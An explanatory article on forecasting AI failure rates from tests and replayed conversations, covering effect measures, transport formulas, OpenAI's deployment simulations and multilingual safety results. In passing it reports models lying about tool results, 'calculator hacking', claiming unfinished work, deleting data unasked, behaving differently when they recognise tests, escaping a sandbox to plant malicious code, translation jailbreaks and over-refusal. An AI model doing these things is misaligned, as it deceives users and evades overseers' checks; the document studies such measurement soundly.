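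The risk difference is the new failure rate minus the old one, and the risk ratio is the new rate divided by the old one. The odds ratio is the new odds of failing divided by the old odds, where the odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. The survival ratio is the new share of conversations that do not fail divided by the old share.

| Measure carried over | Value in the test | Forecast at a 40% baseline | Forecast at a 2% baseline |
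|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −5 points | 35% | −3% (impossible) |
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 24% | 0.96% |
| Survival ratio | 1.056 | 36.7% | −3.4% (impossible) |

All four measures describe the same test result exactly. But in a thousand conversations at the 40% baseline, the developer would expect 350 failures if the difference carried over and 200 if the ratio did.

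Whether a trait is an effect modifier therefore depends on the scale. The software update in the earlier example lowered the failure rate by half a percentage point for both specialists and lay users, so expertise does not modify its effect on the difference scale. Expertise does modify the effect on the ratio scale, because the update removed half of the specialists' failures but only a twelfth of the lay users'. If baselines differ between groups and the update has any effect, the risk difference and the risk ratio cannot both be the same in every group, so a claim that an effect is the same for everyone is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

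The odds ratio for a mixed population is generally not an average of the odds ratios of its groups, so you can't predict it by reweighting them. Colnet and colleagues give an invented trial in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 among women and about 0.17 among men, but 0.26 for everyone together. This difference comes from the arithmetic, not from a flaw in the trial. Risk differences, risk ratios and survival ratios can all be averaged with suitable weights, which for the risk difference are the groups' shares of the population.

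### Which measure carries over best?

Medical statisticians have argued about this for decades. Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference. They prove that, of the measures that can be averaged over groups, it is essentially the only one that can separate the treatment's effect from the baseline both within groups and in the whole population. It therefore needs data on fewer traits. In one of their simulations it needed two, while every other measure needed four.

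Their result is weaker for yes-or-no outcomes such as failure, since no rate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A five-point cut cannot be the same everywhere if some groups start at 2%, because it would give them the impossible −3% in the table.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) develops a 1958 proposal by the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps to use the risk ratio for treatments that lower a risk and the survival ratio for treatments that raise it. Penicillin, for example, causes a severe allergic reaction only in susceptible people who would not have had such a reaction anyway. If susceptibility is equally common in two populations, penicillin causes reactions in the same share of the people who would otherwise have had none, so the survival ratio is the same in both, whatever their baseline risks. For a benefit, the corresponding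 trait might be infection with a strain that penicillin kills. If that trait is equally common in both populations, the drug prevents the same share of the complications that would have occurred, and the risk ratio stays constant.

The choice between a risk ratio and a survival ratio can change a medical decision. A study in Israel reported that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, that ratio gives a forecast of 3.2%. The survival ratio from the same study, which compares the chances of avoiding myocarditis, is 0.999973 and gives a forecast of 1.003%.

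For AI systems, the same reasoning suggests carrying over the risk ratio when a filter repairs bad answers and the survival ratio when it blocks good ones. A filter that repairs half of all bad answers has a risk ratio of 0.5 at any baseline, so the 20% and 1% in the table would be the right forecasts. A filter that wrongly blocks one good answer in twenty has a survival ratio of 0.95 at any baseline. In a test with a 10% baseline, it would raise the failure rate to 14.5%, a risk ratio of 1.45. At a 40% baseline, it would raise the failure rate to 43%, but carrying over the risk ratio from the test would forecast 58%.

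Huitfeldt and colleagues assume that the treatment works in only one direction and that the trait that decides who responds is independent of the baseline risk. Both assumptions are strong, and the filter could easily violate the second. If a population has a 40% failure rate because its questions are unusually difficult, its failures may also be harder to detect, in which case the filter would repair fewer than half of them. Huitfeldt and colleagues also argue that no comparable reasoning supports the odds ratio. A set of traits chosen to capture who responds to treatment makes the odds ratio equal across populations only if it also makes every other measure equal, or if the treatment has no effect. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) disputes a different argument for the odds ratio, that it naturally varies less between groups than the other measures do, and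 attributes this apparent stability to how people choose to write down their models.

In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (2020), Cinelli and Pearl replied to earlier work by Huitfeldt's group, which had described cases where a result can be carried over even though the usual selection diagram has an S node at the outcome and so gives no formula. They take up one of the group's examples, a deliberately absurd trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles in which 17.5% of players and 1% of non-players die. In New York, 5% of people die over the same period without playing. Carrying over the risk ratio would forecast that 87.5% of New Yorkers would die if everyone played, while carrying over the risk difference would forecast 21.5%.

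Cinelli and Pearl answer by drawing the diagram in more detail. A person dies if their health fails or if the gun fires, and the two causes are independent. The S node points at health, because New Yorkers may be in worse health, but not at the gun. The Los Angeles trial shows that the game kills one in six of those who would otherwise have lived (16.5 out of 99). In New York, that gives a death rate of 5% + 1/6 × 95% = 20.8%. The survival ratio gives the same number, but Cinelli and Pearl derive it from stated assumptions about the mechanism, which a critic can challenge one at a time.

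The reasoning leads to a general formula for a system whose safeguard can both repair and spoil answers. If b is the target's baseline, r the share of failures that the safeguard repairs, and h the share of good answers that it spoils, then:

failure rate with the safeguard = (1 − r) × b + h × (1 − b)

Suppose a safeguard repairs half of the bad answers and spoils 5% of the good ones. In a test with a 10% baseline failure rate, it lowers the rate to 9.5%. It would lower a 40% baseline to 23%, but raise a 2% baseline to 5.9%. Carrying over any of the four measures from the test would fail to predict the increase at the 2% baseline.

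One test is not enough to calculate both r and h. Cinelli and Pearl show that it still limits the forecast, which for New York must lie between 16.8% and 20.8%. Two tests with different baselines are enough to calculate both numbers, provided that r and h are the same in both populations. If the developer's second test had a 20% baseline and the safeguard lowered the rate to 14%, the only solution would be r = 0.5 and h = 0.05. Two tests can also refute the assumption that r and h are the same, if the solution includes an impossible value such as a negative probability. A third test provides another check on that assumption.

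Cinelli and Pearl tried the method on three trials of vitamin A for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 1.1% of children died without the supplement and 0.8% with it. In West Java, 4.6% of untreated children died. Cinelli and Pearl used these figures, and the assumption that the supplement kills nobody, to forecast that 3.3% of treated children in West Java would die. The trial found 3.2%. Carrying over Aceh's risk difference would have given 4.3%, while carrying over either its risk ratio or its odds ratio would have given about 3.4%. The ratios came closer than the difference, but deaths were too rare to show which ratio carries over better. Cinelli and Pearl also warn that the assumptions fail where many children die of causes that vitamin A does not affect.

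Each side concedes part of the other's case. Colnet and colleagues accept that the risk difference loses its advantage in the roulette example, and that carrying it over would require accounting for every trait that differs between the populations and predicts death. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that for rare outcomes a constant survival ratio is nearly the same as a constant risk difference. For an AI safeguard, the useful question is whether it removes existing failures, creates new ones, or does both. A developer who doesn't know could test it on two groups with very different baseline failure rates before carrying over any measure of its effect.

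### What reweighting assumes

The forecast of 4.5% used known group shares and exact group rates. In practice, evaluators have to estimate both, often from human ratings of text. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator for this situation. The source data contain AI outputs with human ratings, while the target data contain outputs and the characteristics of raters, but no ratings. A language model also rates all the outputs in both sets, playing a person with the rater's characteristics, and the paper calls these scores persona ratings.

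One way to estimate the target's average rating is to train a model on the source to predict human ratings, with the persona ratings as one of its inputs, and apply it to the target. Another is to reweight the source's human ratings to match the target's mix. The weights also correct for raters who drop out. If people rate only half of the most disturbing conversations, each of those ratings counts double. Guerdan and colleagues combine the two:

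estimate = average prediction in the target + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) in the source

In the health example, suppose the prediction model correctly predicts a 1% failure rate for specialists but predicts 5% for lay users, whose true rate on the panel is 6%. The average prediction for the public is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%. Lay users are 20% of the panel and 70% of the public, so each one on the panel has a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The predictions for them are one point too low, so the correction is 0.2 × 3.5 × 1 = 0.7 points. Adding it gives 4.5%, the correct rate for the public.

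If the predictions are right, the errors on the panel average zero within each group, so wrong group weights do no harm. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it goes wrong only when both the predictions and the weights are wrong. With the lay prediction at 5% and a lay weight of 2 instead of 3.5, it gives 4.2%. That is 0.3 points too low, which is the prediction error of one point times the weight error of 1.5 times the 20% lay share of the panel. The confidence intervals are valid for large samples if the product of the two errors shrinks fast enough, even when each error shrinks slowly.

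Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets, measuring how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average. The first was fully synthetic. The second came from PRISM, a collection of user conversations. Its source data were conversations in which people had been asked to raise controversial topics, and its target data were unguided conversations, with a language model supplying the "human" ratings. The third used real human ratings from DICES, a collection of safety judgements. Its source conversations each contained a single type of harm, while its target conversations contained several.

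| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of source ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

These are averages over many settings, including deliberately severe ones, and even the best method fell short of 95% on the real ratings. Reweighting alone did poorly. With two groups the weights are simple fractions, but here they depended on numerical summaries of whole conversations, and small mistakes there can make some weights enormous. On PRISM, where ratings run from 1 to 100, reweighting alone missed the true average by 25 points, while the plain average missed by 1.3. A developer who reweights on text without a second safeguard can get a worse estimate than one who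 ignores the difference between the populations.

Both routes assume that a given kind of rater, shown a given kind of content, gives the same ratings in the source and the target, which Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift". Both also require overlap. Guerdan and colleagues' simulations varied the mix of raters and content, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, but the effect of concept drift was left to future work. In the health example, if lay users at home meet failures 9% of the time, the estimator will report 4.5%, which is 2.1 points too low, even if the predictions and weights are perfect. Detecting that error requires scored conversations from the public.

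## How well have rates measured on one set of conversations predicted another?

For part of its GPT-5 series, OpenAI forecast how often each new model would misbehave in ChatGPT before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares those forecasts with the rates after release.

GPT-5.4 produced disallowed graphic violence in 16.9% of its answers to OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, it did so in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, or about 0.014%, which is more than a thousand times less often. The task is an effect modifier, since a request for a violent story is much more likely to produce a gory description than a request for a recipe. The difficult set contains far more of these risky tasks than ordinary traffic does.

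### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues' method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. The researchers delete everything after the sampled message in each conversation, and the new model writes the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, labels the reply for each kind of failure, and the share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that failure. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies.

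With c for the conversation up to the user's latest message, this is another transport formula:

P*(failure | do(m)) = Σ_c P(failure | do(m), c) × P*(c)

The developer measures the first factor by running the new model on each conversation, and uses the old model's traffic to approximate P*(c), the mix of conversations the new model will have. As with the sample of real prompts in the health example, the developer needs no data on users' traits. The forecast still assumes that people will bring much the same conversations to the new model as to the old one, and that the new model will reply in the test as it will in the product.

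The conversations also contain the old model's earlier replies, which the new model would have written differently. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Their method does not cover users who change their habits over months.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracks 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, they revised these forecasts using a more realistic replay.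 They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Did replaying beat simpler forecasts?

A developer may only want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Over three releases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and scores on the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the scores predicted no change. Without extremism, replaying was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. If smaller changes are included, the counts are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

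Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures is GPT-5.2's real rate, which a developer would use as the forecast if they assumed no change.

| Failure | No change | Replay forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
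| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. If the forecast is q and the grader finds K failures in N replies, the score is

−(K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)) / N

and lower is better. Replaying scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study gives no support to the hypothesis that it forecasts better overall. Three categories largely decide that average. Replaying gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. With an exact forecast for calculator hacking alone, replaying would have come out slightly ahead.

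Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories. Developers care most about large changes, but they learn which categories changed only after the release, when the forecast is no longer useful. Selecting those categories also puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because by definition it is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them.

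Replaying gave better forecasts than the difficult prompts did. To turn scores on those prompts into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' scores to their real rates. For help with non-violent crime, the line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies and replaying forecast 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4. Replaying scored better in 6 of 9 categories. The difference in average score was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat the result as confirmed because it had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

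Across 60 pairs of model and category, replay forecasts correlated strongly with real rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Part of that correlation arises because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, which a forecast of no change would also get right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, such as 15 or 6.7 when the real rate is 10, and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

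### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI would have expected 17 cases per million GPT-5.4 replies but found 352.

An error like this can come from the conversations or from the test environment. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The conversations and the model are then the same as in real use, so any gap between this replay and the real rate comes from the environment. Any gap between the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations and the replay on GPT-5.4's comes from the change in conversations, because the model and the environment are the same in both. The two errors multiply:

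forecast / real rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

Errors from the change in conversations and from the environment can also cancel out. If the first doubled a forecast and the second halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

With a perfect test environment, the forecast for any category would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5. The environment must therefore have lowered the calculator-hacking forecast by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through a different pipeline from the product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools remain a problem because web searches and file edits depend on things outside the conversation that may have changed since.

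In a selection diagram, a change in conversations puts S nodes at the user's traits, the task or the prompt, and replaying recent traffic corrects for most of the change. A test environment that differs from the product puts an S node at the response, so the developer has to make the test more like the product. The small error from changing conversations was measured only on successive models in one product, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that this result is not evidence of robustness when a new model has very different abilities or tools.

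OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the environment check with a changed pipeline. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. The pipeline changes made it impossible to compare GPT-5.5's real rates fairly with the forecasts OpenAI had published for that model.

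For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that any distortion common to both would cancel. This amounts to carrying over a risk ratio. The same method would have improved the GPT-5.4 forecast for harassment. The replays gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the replayed rates gives 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For help with non-violent crime, however, the same calculation changes a nearly exact forecast of 12.0 to 8.0. The ratio is reliable only if the replay environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor.

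The environment is even harder to copy for coding agents. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, giving it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where guessing would give 50%.

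OpenAI used a similar method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions in its employees' coding work, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of internal use showed an increase similar in size to the forecast.

### A rate that moves while the model stays the same

Even a perfect copy of the product would give a failure rate for only one period. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates within the periods when GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in use. The median variation within one model's period was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The arrival of a new model mattered more only among the categories with the largest swings.

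OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the product rather than in what people asked. The variation still weakens the no-change forecast, because a developer who assumes the old rate will continue has to choose which weeks' rate to use. It is also a reason to replay the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer window, hoping to smooth out seasonal changes, and later concluded that newer data might have worked better.

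### Old public chats in place of current ones

Outside evaluators cannot replay OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, gathered from people who got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to the release of their anonymized chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

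Williams and colleagues report results of this test for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on OpenAI's recent traffic. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 24 or 4 in 100,000 from WildChat, and 17.5 or 5.7 from recent traffic. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would fail more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

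Sheahan and Carroll's post adds o3 and GPT-5 and covers a slightly different set of 19 categories, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the paper's. In the post, 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but failure rates span four orders of magnitude across the categories, so the forecasts still separate common failures from rare ones.

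The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or works through several steps. These categories include lying about tools, calculator hacking and claiming to have finished work, and their errors were about 37 times larger than those in the other categories. The post also gives an average error of only 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so the two figures cannot be the same kind of average. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although the six were also significantly worse on a separate score that allows for small counts.

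A lack of overlap probably explains much of this, because WildChat contains few long tasks with tools. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contained at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in the comparison come from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in OpenAI's coding product, so the test provides little evidence about how well WildChat would predict rates for coding agents.

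Old conversations can reveal a new failure if they contain whatever triggers it. The WildChat conversations predate calculator hacking by more than a year, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often on them as in real use, presumably because people were already asking for arithmetic in 2023.

Outside evaluators also usually cannot see a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge dishonesty. In the paper, the WildChat error for dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times without that reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. In the post, the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

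Rankings of models may carry over better than rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a GPT-5.4 judge marked any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. One explanation is that the same general tendency shapes a model's behaviour in both ordinary chats and high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll think it equally possible that common faults, such as poorly judged refusals, drive both sets of scores.

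### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose the health assistant answers more carefully when it notices signs of a test. A lay user who asks about a medicine at home then faces a higher failure rate than a lay user who asked the same thing on the panel. In the selection diagram, an S node points at the response or, if the diagram leaves responses out, at failure itself. Scoring more panel conversations makes the estimate of the panel's failure rate more precise but doesn't remove the gap between that rate and the rate at home.

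Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2's conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

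A model that can identify a test when asked might not do so unprompted while working, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures the team tried.

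Replays of agentic work may be easier to recognize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mix of models, so part of the difference may reflect Astra's own tendencies. OpenAI places more weight on a test in which a judge model tried to identify the real run and chose Astra's replay instead 42.6% of the time.

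Awareness affects the failure rate only if it changes behaviour. In the same replay, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, a 53% reduction. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so the difference between the models remained. But this check depends on the models writing down what they notice, and OpenAI also reports that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than Sol does.

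Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Evaluation awareness could also make a measured rate too high. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by planting malicious code in open-source software. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing real is at stake, the 12% rate overstates how often it would attack on a live network. The institute is running further experiments to test this possibility.

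### How far benchmark prompts are from ordinary ones

Developers often measure safety on public sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in these two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. The benchmark prompts were about a third as similar to the real queries as they were to one another. Average similarity was 0.057 versus 0.18 when measured by shared words, and 0.055 versus 0.19 when measured with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning.

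The two benchmarks were also roughly as far from each other as from ordinary traffic, so a developer who runs both cannot assume that real use falls between them.

Kaur calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts has, with 95% confidence, a harm rate below 0.57% on prompts of that kind, if the prompts count as independent trials. The score sets no upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary traffic without an assumption that connects that traffic to the benchmark, because all the harm might come from a kind of request that is common in use but rare in the benchmark.

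The distances do not show that the failure rates differ, because two sets of prompts can share little vocabulary and still produce failures equally often. They also do not show that the benchmarks are poor substitutes for real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains ordinary use, and AdvBench could be far from that but close to what attackers type, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

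### How much does the task explain?

Differences in tasks seem to explain little of the prediction error between successive chat models in one product, but much of it when the source conversations were selected for difficult tasks or lack a kind of task. A developer updating a chat assistant can reasonably replay last month's conversations, but a developer adding tools to it for the first time has no suitable conversations to replay.

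Broad labels such as "coding" or "chat" may also hide differences within a task. When the UK AI Security Institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in its instructions, Astra went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs, down from 60 of 499. Both versions would have the same label in most records of task type. Replaying whole conversations avoids this problem because it keeps the exact wording.

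Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, OpenAI, which wrote the grading instructions and ran the check. The same grader labelled the replayed replies and the real ones, so a consistent mistake would affect both. If it missed half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the measured outcome could match perfectly while both were half the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader has lower precision for fabricated facts. Replaying also misses rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure any that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

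The ChatGPT results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and everything that reaches the models through other companies' software. If a hospital built its own assistant on one of these models and let patients upload test results, the data would include no conversations like its own.

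## Does the user's language change the failure rate?

Replaying last month's conversations tests a new model in the languages people used, so a developer doesn't have to assume, as with an English benchmark, that the failure rate is the same in every language. That assumption was badly wrong for GPT-4 in 2023. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that when Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text to train on, the share that got past the model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Recent gaps are much smaller, and some models now give unsafe answers more often in English.

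### The same prompts in several languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five companies on 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. A configuration is a model with a particular randomness setting, and each one answered every prompt ten times. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok models, failed more often in English than in low-resource languages. On average, the Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

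The strongest models may show no gap between English and other languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on a sample in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because a quarter of the four-language sample is English, Gemini's average in the other three languages must be about 0.49, a gap of 0.16 rather than 0.12.

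The effect of language varies more among open models. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translation raised the unsafe-answer rate of the open model Olmo from 0% to 13.7% on one benchmark, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite for a small Llama model, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). Whether a model is safer in English can apparently depend on the prompts as well as the model.

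*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to these attempts were acceptable. On privacy, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The exercise dates from February 2025 and used a single run per language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only one later joint exercise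 by the same network, a test of AI agents in July 2025.

For factual questions, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives each model's score on a translated exam as a percentage of its English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. These percentages understate the gap in errors. If both models answered 90% of the English questions correctly, Fable's error rate would rise from 10% in English to 11% in Yoruba, and Haiku's to 22%.

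A developer can also test several languages and publish only one number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless when the model ran without a system prompt, a failure rate of 5.3% pooled over seven languages. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, the same figure could come from a model that never failed in six languages and failed 37% of the time in the seventh. The card also reports that the model refused 0% of harmless requests in the same configuration, which means that the rate was zero in each of the seven languages.

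### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose the health assistant's measured failure rate is 4% in logged English conversations and 7% in Spanish ones. The gap could come from the language itself, the grader, or something else that differs between the people who write in each language. Each explanation has its own causal diagram and calls for a different correction.

If the user's language changes what the model does, the diagram contains the path language → prompt → response → failure, and language is an effect modifier. When the target population has a different mix of languages, an S node points at language. The developer then needs a failure rate for each language so it can reweight by language as it did by expertise.

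If the language changes only how well the grader detects failures, the diagram needs a separate node for the grader's verdict, with arrows from both failure and language. In this case the model fails equally often in both languages, and weighting the recorded rates by language would carry the grader's mistakes into the forecast. The developer has to correct the recorded rate within each language for those mistakes before weighting.

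Language may also be a proxy for another trait that affects failure, as writing style was for expertise. People who write in Spanish may live in different countries, have had different schooling or ask about different things. For example, country may affect both the language people use and the tasks they bring, and the task may affect the failure rate. The developer should then adjust for task, or for whichever trait affects failure, instead of language.

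A matched-translation test can separate the first explanation from the third. The developer translates the same English prompts into Spanish and runs both sets through the model. Because the developer now chooses the language, it no longer depends on the user's country, schooling or task. If the Spanish versions fail 7% of the time, language accounts for the whole gap in the logs. If they fail 4% of the time, the gap comes from who writes in Spanish and what they ask. If they fail 5% of the time, language accounts for one point of the gap, and differences in users and tasks account for the other two. The grader could still be producing the gap in any of these cases, so someone who reads Spanish has to check its verdicts.

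Without a matched test, the developer can only adjust for recorded traits. Anthropic did this when it compared the values Claude expresses in the 20 languages people use most with it. According to The Decoder, the study drew on 309,815 conversations from May 2026 and controlled for task, topic and the user's values. Schooling is not among these controls, so it could explain some of the remaining differences. A Claude model also assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that they varied with language.

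Translating an English request about an American military base into Korean changes only the language, while a Korean request about a Korean base also changes the setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests both changes using 670 tasks in all four combinations of English or Korean wording and American or Korean setting, plus 565 tasks with no particular setting in both languages. It gives 14 models a harm score from 0 to 100, weighted by severity. Switching to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

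Most of the 10-point gap came from the way the prompts were written. Experts had refined them against American models, using techniques such as role-play that may work less well in translation. When Lee and colleagues reduced each prompt to a plain request, the average gap between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points. Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often, so part of the apparent gain in safety made them less useful to people with ordinary questions.

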